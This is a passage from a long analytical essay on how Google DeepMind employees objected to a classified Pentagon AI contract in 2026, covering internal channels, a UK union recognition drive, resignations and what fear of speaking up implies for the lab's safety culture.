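Reviewers could also see what the drone contest was for. Turner argues that the classified deal prevents this kind of review, because Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it will never learn about. He has a point, though reviewers could still have rejected the contract for that reason. Timing may also have mattered, since Google left the contest about two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, when refusing a single project probably seemed less dangerous.

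Two successes are too few to show which difference mattered most. Both involved a specific use and an easy way for the company to back out, while a mass protest explains only Maven's success.

### How the routes score

The first column below covers reported punishment only, since a blocked promotion might never become public.

| Route | Safe to use? | Answer from someone with authority? | Able to change the decision? |
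|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline and other official channels | Written protection for reports of violations; unclear for moral objections | DeepMind promises an outcome within 90 days for whistleblowing reports | Perhaps for misconduct or safety; no stated process for lawful contracts |
| Turner's email to three chief executives | Yes | No | The recipients had the power, but there is no sign that they used it |
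| Internal discussion channels | Yes for Turner; Google deleted some of Liguori's posts | No | Only by influencing people who read them |
| Petition to Dean, and the lunch | Yes | Yes, though Dean did not have the final say | Possibly, through Dean's influence on Pichai |
| Proposal to Hassabis | Yes | He referred it to staff who never gave a verdict | Possibly, if they had evaluated it in time |
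| Liguori's letter and meeting request | Yes | A manager refused the discussion | No, the team did not control the contract |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | No reported punishment | Partly, at a staff meeting | It did not end the contracts |
| Petition to restore the weapons ban, 2025 | Disputed: an organiser says Google dismissed them, but Google concluded that they had resigned | None reported | It did not restore the ban |
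| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | No reported punishment | Only a general memo | Very unlikely, as Google signed the same day |
| Maven protest, 2018 | No reported dismissals for signing | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics review of the drone contest, 2026 | Not a staff protest | Yes | Yes |

Most of these routes were safer than the October reports might suggest, at least for people who wrote letters and messages, but they were much less effective at getting an answer. Employees who knew this record might keep quiet because objecting seemed a wasted effort, even if they feared no one.

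### Hearing an objection and rejecting it

Google could reply that its leaders understood the objections and disagreed with them. Newspapers had reported the arguments for months, and Hassabis had defended national security work to DeepMind staff in January. The signatories were a small minority of the workforce, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues supported the deal or didn't care. The critics also disagreed among themselves about whether Google should refuse all classified work. A company can't give each of these groups a veto, and employees can't conclude that nobody listened just because they lost the argument.

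This reply is right about the third test. A channel can be able to change decisions without changing every one, and Google had real reasons to sign, including the fear of being treated like Anthropic. The reply is less convincing on the second test. Someone who has considered an objection can usually say why it failed. After signing, Google could have told staff that it had asked for binding limits and the Pentagon had refused, or that it had never asked because it thought elected governments should decide. Classification might have prevented Google from sharing some details, but probably not all of them.

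In January, three months before Google signed a contract without a veto, Hassabis made a general case for working with democratic governments. Turner accepted much of that case, and his proposal would have let Google sell the military a great deal. He wanted to know why the company couldn't insist on two limits, and Hassabis didn't address that in his remarks.

A proper answer might not have kept him, because he left over the terms of the deal and an explanation would not have changed them. But if the policy staff had rejected his proposal in the first week of April, he would have had about three weeks before the signing to improve it or take it to someone else.

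## Unions, resignations and speaking to the press

Employees whose objections fail inside a company can keep objecting, give up or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called staying and trying to change an organisation "voice" and leaving it "exit". One of his examples was Nigeria's state-owned railway, which gave poor service for years even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who minded most switched first and stopped complaining to the railway, which could bear the lost income because the government covered it.

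Google can also do without a few engineers, and those who object most to military work are probably the most likely to leave. But leaving solves less for them than switching to lorries did for the railway's customers, who no longer had to put up with bad trains. An engineer who resigns over autonomous weapons still has to live with them if anyone builds them, so she has a reason to keep objecting from outside, often through the press.

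An employer can demote or dismiss only people who still work there, so fear of retaliation should lead some objectors to keep quiet and others to resign. Those who resign have no job to lose and can speak more freely, unless their contract still forbids criticism, as many DeepMind contracts do. A union tries to make speaking up safer for people who stay by letting them object together, through representatives, without each having to give their name to a manager.

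### The union drive at DeepMind

United Tech and Allied Workers, the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), is organising DeepMind's London staff together with Unite, another large British union. The two had already tried to organise Google's whole British workforce over general workplace complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay, and the handling of discipline and grievances. That effort led to a formal application, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025).

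The main grievance at DeepMind was Google's removal of the ban on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists demands for an independent ethics oversight body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The organisers also want protection for whistleblowers. Computer Weekly described a larger aim of stopping Israel and the American military from using the staff's technology at all. A right to refuse would not achieve that, because Google could give the work to someone willing.

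In early May 2026 the unions asked Google to recognise them, after 98% of voting CWU members at DeepMind backed the request. The vote is weak evidence of support among staff as a whole, because people who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it. Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's wider workforce had not voted. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* was therefore premature to report that DeepMind employees had "voted to unionize".

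Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Turner might have disagreed, because he had waited that April for an answer to his proposal and not received one. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind had also argued at first that unions were undemocratic. This argument was weak because the union would need to win a vote of the staff it wanted to represent.

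By 1 December a vote was approaching among about 1,200 London employees, but there are no reports of a result. Organisers hoped that more than half the office would take part. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had agreed a month earlier to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. This is weak evidence that Google's attitude had changed, because a new law had just given unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect's recruiters can talk to staff there, but Google doesn't have to bargain with them.

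### How British recognition works

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal, to order recognition. The official guide, *Statutory Recognition*, covers applications made since 30 October 2026. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The union writes to the employer, naming the group of workers it wants to represent, which the law calls the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer talks.
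2. If the employer offers talks, the two sides have 20 working days to reach an agreement, and they can extend this period if both want to.
3. If the talks fail, the union applies to the CAC. At least 10% of the workers in the bargaining unit must be members. The government may lower this figure to as little as 2%, but Osborne Clarke, a law firm, notes that it has to make new regulations first.
4. The employer has five working days to respond and to send the CAC the names, dates of birth and job categories of the workers in the unit. If it fails to do so and then ignores an order to comply, the CAC can declare the union recognised.
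5. If the CAC accepts the application, the two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the CAC decides if they can't. It then checks that the application is still valid for any new unit.
6. The CAC may recognise the union without a ballot if more than half the workers in the unit are members. Otherwise they vote, and the union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast.
7. The two sides agree on how to bargain. If they can't, the CAC sets a procedure that is legally enforceable unless they agree otherwise.

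Most applications pass the acceptance stage, according to the *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) of the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC). The choice of bargaining unit can be a bigger risk to a union. A union with 300 members at DeepMind in London would represent 25% of a unit of 1,200, but only about 4% of Google's roughly 7,000 British employees. If the CAC chose the larger unit and the union had few members elsewhere in the company, the application would fail.

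Ballots have become much easier for unions to win. Until April 2026 a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit, but now it needs only the majority. In a unit of 1,200, the 40% rule required 480 votes in favour, so a union that won by 370 to 330 would have failed then but would succeed now. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) adds that unions no longer have to show beforehand that most workers are likely to support them, which they used to do with petitions.

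Both changes matter when employees fear retaliation. An employee who was too afraid to vote used to count, in effect, against recognition, but now doesn't affect the result. The union can also apply without collecting hundreds of signatures. The application goes to the employer, so it would not normally name individual supporters. If the CAC needs to count members, it compares the union's list with the employer's and keeps both confidential. An engineer can therefore support recognition without Google finding out, whereas Google could see who posted in an internal channel.

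Applying too early is risky because once the CAC has accepted an application, the same union can't apply for substantially the same bargaining unit again for three years. If the union lost a close ballot in December, DeepMind's staff might have to wait until late 2029 for another chance at recognition, unless Google agreed to it voluntarily.

### What a recognised union could bargain over

The law requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The employer must also consult a recognised union about staff training if the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) has set the bargaining procedure. The law does not require an employer to bargain or consult over an ethics body, extra protection for whistleblowers or a right to refuse military projects.

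DeepMind's management has made this argument to the organisers. Steinhorn reports that management said staff may negotiate only over "holiday pay and hours". That leaves out ordinary pay, but the company is largely right that the law can force it to discuss only pay, hours and holidays. The unions had asked to negotiate over those three subjects in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

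However, the law sets only a minimum, and Google could agree to discuss anything else. Staff could, for example, offer to accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for a written right to refuse weapons work. They might also make part of the demand about pay, by asking that anyone who declines a military project keep the same salary and bonus. Google might resist even that, and recognition would oblige it to negotiate but not to agree. A union could also organise a strike for the right to refuse, even without recognition.

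The right to refuse is probably the easiest of the three demands for Google to accept, because managers could usually move an objector to one of DeepMind's many projects with no direct military purpose. The right would be harder to define for someone who improves Gemini in general, because the Pentagon uses the same family of models as everyone else. An independent ethics body would be more ambitious. If it could block contracts, Google would give up some control over whom it sells to.

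Union membership can help an engineer who fears retaliation even if the employer doesn't recognise the union, because British workers can still take a union representative to a disciplinary hearing. The representative can't prevent a dismissal but can advise the engineer and witness the hearing.

### Who left, and why

Turner left on 9 June 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he wrote that "I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" after the classified deal, which had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026), in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, takes this as evidence that he left because of the signing rather than an older plan. But Turner also said he thought he would have stayed "a few more months" without the deal, so it may have hastened a departure that was already likely. His stated reason is more credible because he left without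 a new job, even though an AI researcher who moves to a competitor can usually expect a large bonus.

René Mayrhofer, the director of Android security, announced his resignation in June. According to Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, he objected to Google's AI contracts with the Pentagon, said that management had lost its moral compass and called his decision "unavoidable". He worked for Google rather than DeepMind, so his resignation shows that the objections were not limited to DeepMind staff.

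Jeff Dean's departure in August should not be counted as a protest. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he was leaving after 27 years. He left to found a start-up that will automate scientific experiments, and several senior Google researchers joined him. Some people suspected a connection with the classified deal because he had supported Anthropic in court, but he has not said there was one, and the start-up is enough to explain his departure. Still, objectors at Google lost one of the few powerful people they could appeal to.

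Kirsch resigned in early October over the company's inability to control how the Pentagon uses its AI. Liguori followed on 20 October. Biddle recounts that she had been on a "personal sick-out", using sick leave and holiday, since the day after Google announced the classified deal in April.

Her reasons went beyond the contracts. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the laboratory's technology would benefit society overall. She could imagine AI helping to decarbonise electricity grids, her own field, but she called this "a fantasy world" and thought the companies were racing to build a different kind of AI. She told Breese that she had seen value in fighting from the inside and had tried it until the mental toll and her disgust with the company became too great. She told Steinhorn that she had lost the motivation for her daily work.

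None of these people gave fear of retaliation as the reason for leaving. Liguori described a workplace where people were afraid, but she left because of what the company was doing. The known resignations suggest that people left because they objected, failed to change the decision and no longer wanted to take part. Fear may have driven out some of the other employees the BBC mentioned, who have not publicly explained why they left.

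### Whether leaving had any effect

About two weeks after Liguori's interview with the BBC, Google promised not to enforce the criticism clause against former staff, which is the best evidence that leaving works. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the company was also looking to amend existing contracts, which would be a larger concession, and credited Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn's sources were Liguori and supporters of the union, who have reason to believe that public pressure works.

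The timing alone doesn't show that Liguori caused the change. Google may already have planned it, since it had recently dropped the restriction from new contracts. The union vote was also getting closer, and managers may have wanted to remove a grievance that organisers could use. Any resignation at a company as large as Google will come shortly before some policy change by chance.

Besides the timing, her colleagues' complaints link her interview to the executive's assurance. She therefore probably had an influence, but this evidence doesn't show how much longer Google would have kept the policy if she had stayed silent.

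No similar concession followed the departures of Mayrhofer, who publicly accused management in June, or Turner, who published a long essay in July. Liguori, unlike them, revealed a specific and embarrassing fact that hundreds of colleagues could check for themselves. The concession therefore seems to have come more from what she told the press than from the loss of her work. She could have told the BBC while still employed, but Google could then have dismissed her for it.

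Google also lost little by the concession, since it says it never meant to use the right it gave up, whereas leaving the classified deal would risk a confrontation with the American government. The military contracts that Turner, Kirsch and Liguori objected to remain in force. Six months is a short time to judge by, though. The Maven protests still made Pentagon officials wary of Google eight years later, so this year's departures may yet affect a future negotiation.

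### Who replaces the objectors

One of the BBC's anonymous sources expected a "changing of the guard", with early-career recruits replacing those who leave. Job seekers now know, or can easily find out, that Google sells AI to the Pentagon, and those who strongly object will often apply elsewhere. The newcomers should therefore mind the work less, on average, than the people they replace, even if Google doesn't select for that.

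Resigning can also weaken the union. If 50 supporters resigned in protest before a ballot that the union would have won by 370 to 330, and their replacements didn't vote, the union would lose by 330 to 320. Liguori was part of the union effort and gave up her vote when she resigned.

Under the changed criticism clause, the recruits who are free to criticise Google later are also less likely to want to.

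There is no public count of how many objectors have left or who took their jobs, so the replacement of objectors by more willing recruits is a forecast. It could be wrong, because students may come to dislike military AI more than today's engineers do, and some recruits will change their minds once they see the work, as did Liguori, who knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined.

### What outsiders hear

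Journalists learn about DeepMind mainly from people who have left or who speak anonymously, and neither group is typical of the staff. Employees who support the classified deal have little reason to call a reporter, and people who leave for a better salary don't usually publish a letter about it. A reader who knows only the published resignations could easily overestimate how many staff object.

Fear of retaliation makes opposition to military work look smaller than it is, since some people who object will stay silent. The error that makes it look larger won't necessarily cancel this out, because nobody knows the size of either error. If staff can vote in secret, the union ballot may give a better estimate of opinion in the London office than interviews would, though some may vote for the union because of pay.

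Former employees also have older information. Liguori appears to have done little or no work for Google in the six months before she told the BBC that people there were scared, though she knew colleagues and union organisers who could keep her informed. Anonymous employees have more recent knowledge, but readers can't judge their seniority or motives. Kirsch's public criticism was unusually valuable because he was identifiable and still on the staff when he made it.

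### Whether staff are losing their leverage

Kirsch has argued that employees' leverage shrinks as AI models improve. Staff can influence a company because it needs them to build its next model. As models take over more of that work, the company loses less when a researcher leaves or refuses a project, so it has less reason to listen. Obsolete makes the same argument, pointing out that AI workers are trying to make themselves obsolete and that if they succeed, "your leverage goes away first". DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that this is why they want to unionise now.

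DeepMind staff may be right that they are hard to replace for now. Steinhorn reports that departures are a major worry for DeepMind's human resources team, and that the company has made no layoffs in years. The field also moves so fast that a model may be out of date by the time a new employee has learned to work on it. Liguori thinks the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she added that DeepMind's staff were not close to one. A strike in London would probably slow work on Gemini rather than stop it, because many of the people who build it work in California and would not be in the bargaining unit.

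The claim that researchers are scarce and the prediction that newcomers will replace the objectors could both be true, but of different people. Google tried hard to keep Dean, but it may be able to replace a junior engineer within months. If so, most objectors have little leverage on their own and need the support of a union or a famous colleague.

Leverage might also rise before it falls. If AI tools let one researcher do the work of five, the company loses five times as much work when that researcher leaves, as long as the tools still need someone to direct them. Kirsch's argument is strongest for the later stage, when the tools no longer need anyone to direct them. Nobody can say when that stage will come, so staff who wait for their leverage to peak could easily wait too long.

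A written agreement could still protect staff after they lose the leverage that won it. If Google agreed to a right to refuse military projects while it still needed its researchers, it would have to break or renegotiate the agreement to remove that right later. But British law has a procedure for ending a union's recognition, and a right to refuse work is of little use to someone whom an AI model has replaced.

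## What fear of speaking says about a laboratory's safety culture

If DeepMind staff are afraid to criticise a Pentagon contract, they may also keep quiet when they find something dangerous in Gemini. That would matter even to people who have no objection to military AI. The argument goes like this:

1. Many DeepMind staff are afraid to criticise Google's military work.
2. People who are afraid to criticise one thing will hold back warnings about others.
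3. A laboratory that builds dangerous systems depends on its staff to warn it.
4. DeepMind therefore has a weak safety culture, meaning that its habits and incentives discourage people from reporting dangers or managers from acting on the reports.

### How common the fear is

The October reports can't show that many staff are afraid. DeepMind has about 1,200 employees in London, and a journalist looking for a few frightened ones could find them whether 2% (24 people) or 60% (720 people) were afraid. The interviewees also weren't a random sample, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist and the most frightened employees probably wouldn't talk at all.

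A high rate of fear about speaking up might be normal for a large employer. *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, describes interviews with nearly 200 people at a leading high-technology company. About half felt it was unsafe to speak up or challenge the usual ways of doing things, although the company had an ombudsperson and formal grievance procedures. In the 2023 staff survey of England's National Health Service, about 62% of respondents said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, while the rest disagreed or were unsure.

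If half of DeepMind's staff were afraid to speak, the laboratory might be no worse than many other employers. That would be little reassurance, because most employers don't build systems that their own leaders consider potentially catastrophic. But it would mean that the fear was not specific to DeepMind or its military contracts.

### From military contracts to technical dangers

An engineer who reports that Gemini mistakes ambulances for military vehicles is giving managers information they need to sell a product that works. If she calls the contract shameful, she is telling them that they made a bad decision. Managers could easily welcome the safety report and resent the moral objection, and an engineer who knows this might feel safe making only the report.

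The contract clause bans public criticism, so it doesn't stop her from telling a manager about a danger either. The BBC reported that staff were scared to speak about AI safety as well as warfare, but it linked this fear to the clause. The report is therefore evidence that the public may not hear about dangers, and much weaker evidence that managers don't.

Staff have also criticised the military work quite openly in internal channels, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had criticised the classified deal in public. Such criticism would be surprising if fear had silenced most of the laboratory, though it is weaker evidence about junior staff, who had more to lose.

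The distinction between the two kinds of speech no longer holds when a safety report would lose the company a deal or delay a product. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the feeling that the laboratory had to catch up. An engineer who found a serious flaw that summer would have had to ask exhausted colleagues to delay a model that was already late. No one told Nolan that they had hidden a flaw, and three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding. But such pressure could discourage even someone who had never thought about military contracts from reporting a flaw.

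Some AI researchers say fear suppresses warnings about safety. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns and that some feared retaliation. But 11 of the 13 came from OpenAI. Neel Nanda, the only one then working at DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about and was not criticising how his employer treated whistleblowers.

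### What research on speaking up has found

Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, began studying this subject by accident. She wanted to know whether better hospital teams make fewer drug errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she surveyed staff in eight units of two teaching hospitals about their teams, while medical investigators counted drug errors over about six months using patients' charts and staff reports.

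The rate of detected errors varied about tenfold between units. To Edmondson's surprise, the units with better leadership and working relationships tended to have more detected errors. She suspected that these teams were more willing to admit mistakes. To check, she had a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observe the units and interview their staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

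Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made. But Edmondson's explanation is plausible, and it makes a laboratory's safety record hard to interpret. If DeepMind's staff report few dangers, there may be few dangers or many that nobody mentions.

Edmondson later used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at one manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors. Since teams in the same company differed, members of a DeepMind research group could fear Google's lawyers and still discuss technical problems frankly. This is probably the best reason to doubt that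 staff who are afraid to criticise military work are also afraid to speak about other subjects.

Rank matters too. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns for *Making It Safe* (2006). Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The differences were smaller where the doctors in charge invited and appreciated others' contributions. If laboratories are similar, outspoken directors and well-known researchers at DeepMind are a poor guide to what a new engineer would dare to say.

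Some of Nolan's sources described Hassabis as distant. A former employee called him "known but not seen", and an engineer could not recall him ever walking around the office where people work on Gemini. Google replied that he was often in the London office. Either way, an engineer with a worrying test result would normally take it to a team leader, whose reaction probably matters more than how often the chief executive is in the office.

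Later research has mostly supported Edmondson's findings. In *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (2017), Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. They found that people who felt safer tended to share more information and learn more from their work. Much of this evidence comes from surveys that can't establish cause and effect. Feeling safe may lead people to speak up, but they may also feel safe because they once spoke up and nothing bad happened.

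People keep quiet because they think speaking up is futile, as well as because they fear punishment. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They gave the two reasons about equally often. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), which combined earlier studies with new data, found that feeling safe was more closely related to whether people held things back, while believing they had influence was more closely related to whether they spoke up. If that applies to DeepMind, protecting staff from retaliation would not be enough to make them raise concerns that they expect managers to ignore.

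None of these studies tested whether people who are afraid to object on moral grounds also withhold technical warnings. Detert and Edmondson's interviews come closest. Their interviewees withheld even harmless suggestions for improving products, and some were frightened by vague stories of a colleague who had said something in public and then disappeared from the company. This is some evidence that fear spreads beyond the subject that caused it. Google's dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins could easily have become such stories.

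### The Columbia accident

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is good evidence that organisations running dangerous technology depend on warnings from their staff. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. During the flight, NASA engineers made three requests for images of the wing, but managers didn't obtain any.

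The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent inquiry, published its report that August. The report describes an email in which Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, called the decision not to seek images "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his readers of the agency's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something was not safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Other engineers told the board they had expected ridicule if they pressed their concerns. The board concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

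A laboratory can also find dangers through automated tests and outside evaluators, but staff choose many of the tests and decide which results to pass on, and outsiders can examine only what the company shows them. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. As a campaigner, she has an interest in saying so, but the engineers who understood the risk from the foam were in the position she describes.

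Fear was only part of the problem at NASA. The engineers did ask for images, and managers turned them down. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. If Rocha had sent his email, the managers might have rejected that too. A laboratory can therefore have a weak safety culture even if nobody there is afraid to speak up.

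At DeepMind, the failure to respond to objections is better documented than the fear of raising them. Turner was willing to speak, but the policy staff Hassabis asked to evaluate his proposal never gave him a verdict. The proposal concerned a contract rather than a technical fault, so his case doesn't show how the laboratory treats reports of dangerous model behaviour. The Columbia board could read internal emails and question everyone involved, but nobody outside Google has had comparable access to DeepMind.

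### Whether a trusted insider is enough

Hassabis and his critics disagree about what should happen to a serious warning once it reaches the top. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he tried to obtain formal safeguards. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", without relying on Google's good intentions. He later focused on building "real trust" with Google's leaders so that he would have a say in any safety issue that came up. He now doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

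OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is probably the best evidence for his view. Its board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. Google's record with boards is no better. In 2019 it set up an outside advisory council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later, after staff protested about one member.

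Someone in Hassabis's position also has advantages that an outside board lacks. He understands the technology, hears about problems early and can persuade a colleague in private before anyone has taken a public position. A board that meets four times a year might learn of a dangerous model only after the company has released it. If a trusted insider prevents something bad, outsiders may never hear about it, so his successes are harder to see than his failures.

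In his essay *Trust is not Governance*, Andreas Kirsch writes that an independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, but that it held one informal meeting in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned. He also cites the removal of the weapons ban, and calls the Pentagon contract the litmus test of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust.

Turner asks what Hassabis's seat at the table has achieved. Hassabis held it while Google negotiated the classified deal, which contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined. He adds that Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks the signatories should explain how the deal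 is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold to it, or resign.

The missing concessions don't prove that Hassabis lacks influence at Google. He may never have asked for binding limits, since he had told staff in January that he was comfortable with the company's national security work. In that case, whatever influence he has would not help staff who disagree with him and hoped he would use it on their behalf.

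Leadership can also change. When Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August, some staff wondered whether he would eventually leave. According to Nolan, an engineer said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google described his new role as an expanded one and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may well keep his influence, but an engineer who trusted him to handle a dangerous finding would have to decide again whether to trust Koray Kavukcuoglu. A written right to an independent review would not depend on who was in charge.

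Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. The Columbia board similarly recommended that NASA have an independent engineering authority with control over safety requirements, funded separately from the shuttle programme and with no responsibility for its schedule or costs. The people deciding whether a flight was safe would then have had less reason to worry about delaying it.

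Independence from Google doesn't guarantee that people will speak up, though. Turner himself recounts that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed at a conference to push the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to issue a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of its members. According to Turner, neither appeared. Google couldn't dismiss Russell or the association's members, so fear of losing a job there doesn't explain their silence. Members of an outside review body might be just as quiet unless they had a duty to publish their findings.

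Hassabis does support another kind of outside check. In July 2026 he called on the United States to create a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. So he and his critics agree that the public shouldn't have to rely entirely on a company's judgment.

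They still differ over checks inside the company. The watchdog Hassabis wants would examine models, while Turner's review body would examine what Google lets its customers do with them. The watchdog could approve Gemini as safe to release without considering whether the Pentagon should be free to use it for any lawful purpose. It could give an engineer another place to take a safety concern, but only if it accepted reports from staff and her contract let her make them.

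Kirsch and Turner are more persuasive than Hassabis about what outsiders should accept as evidence, because nobody outside the company can check what he says in private, and the one decision outsiders can examine closely went against the objectors. His argument about badly designed boards is stronger than theirs, since the OpenAI and Google examples show how quickly such boards can collapse. Turner's conditions partly answer that objection, but no one has shown that a review body with those protections would survive a confrontation with a chief executive and most of the staff.

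### What the laboratories promise their staff

The Future of Life Institute surveyed laboratories about their whistleblowing rules and also grades their overall safety. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its exit agreements. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Those grades cover much more than the treatment of staff, so the small difference between them is weak evidence of whether an engineer can safely report a danger.

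Promises about criticism are more revealing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and to give staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI released most of its former employees from non-disparagement clauses in 2024, while DeepMind has so far only promised not to enforce its old ones. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading laboratory with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's, but she is a party to the dispute and could compare only the contracts she was able to learn about.

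Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind gave the institute deadlines for handling reports. If it keeps to them, an engineer there may get an answer sooner than one at OpenAI. But staff and outsiders can hold a company to a published policy more easily than to answers on a questionnaire.

California's SB 53 also sets a legal minimum for all three companies. It requires large developers to let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates and pass reports to its directors and officers at least quarterly. An engineer in London can't count on these protections, because they are part of California's employment law.

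DeepMind therefore trails OpenAI on publishing its rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic on freeing staff to criticise. This comparison covers only documents, and a company with excellent documents could still have a workforce that is frightened or too loyal to object. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic were "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. That is a rival's impression, but staff who trust their leaders completely may not look for problems.

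### Measurements that would settle the matter

Google could find out how common the fear is through an anonymous staff survey. The survey would need separate questions about reporting a technical danger to a manager, criticising a contract inside the company and criticising it in public. It should also ask whether people have kept a concern to themselves in the past year and, if so, whether they feared the consequences or expected nothing to change. Google could then compare answers by rank, office and team, if the groups were large enough to keep people anonymous.

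An outside organisation would have to run the survey, because staff who feel watched won't trust an anonymous form from their employer. Many people would also need to answer. Suppose half of the 1,200 London staff replied and 30% of those, or 180 people, said they were afraid. If none of the 600 who didn't reply were afraid, the true share would be 15%, but if all of them were, it would be 65%.

In 2025 Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff actually use. There are no reports that Google has published such a survey of DeepMind.

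The company could also publish how many concerns staff raise, how long they wait for an answer and how often a concern changes a decision. England's National Health Service does part of this. In 2023–24, staff took more than 32,000 cases to its Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who help people raise concerns. A high number isn't necessarily bad, as Edmondson's hospital study suggests. A laboratory that received 60 reports and resolved 45 might well be safer than one that received four and resolved them all. The counts would therefore be most useful alongside the survey.

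Auditors with access to personnel files could compare promotion rates between staff who raised concerns and similar colleagues who didn't, which might reveal retaliation that never becomes public. The numbers would probably be small. If 20% of the colleagues were promoted, about 8 of 40 people who had raised concerns should have been promoted too. If only 4 were, chance alone would produce a result that low about 8% of the time. The auditors would have to read the files and interview people before drawing a conclusion, and repeat the comparison over several years.

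They could also sample closed cases and check whether the person who decided each one had the authority and expertise to do so, and whether the engineer ever heard the reason. If staff said they would readily report a flaw in Gemini, and the files showed that managers acted on such reports, the argument that fear of criticising military work indicates a weak safety culture would fail. The argument would be much stronger if the people afraid to criticise the Pentagon deal were also the ones who admitted to holding back technical warnings.
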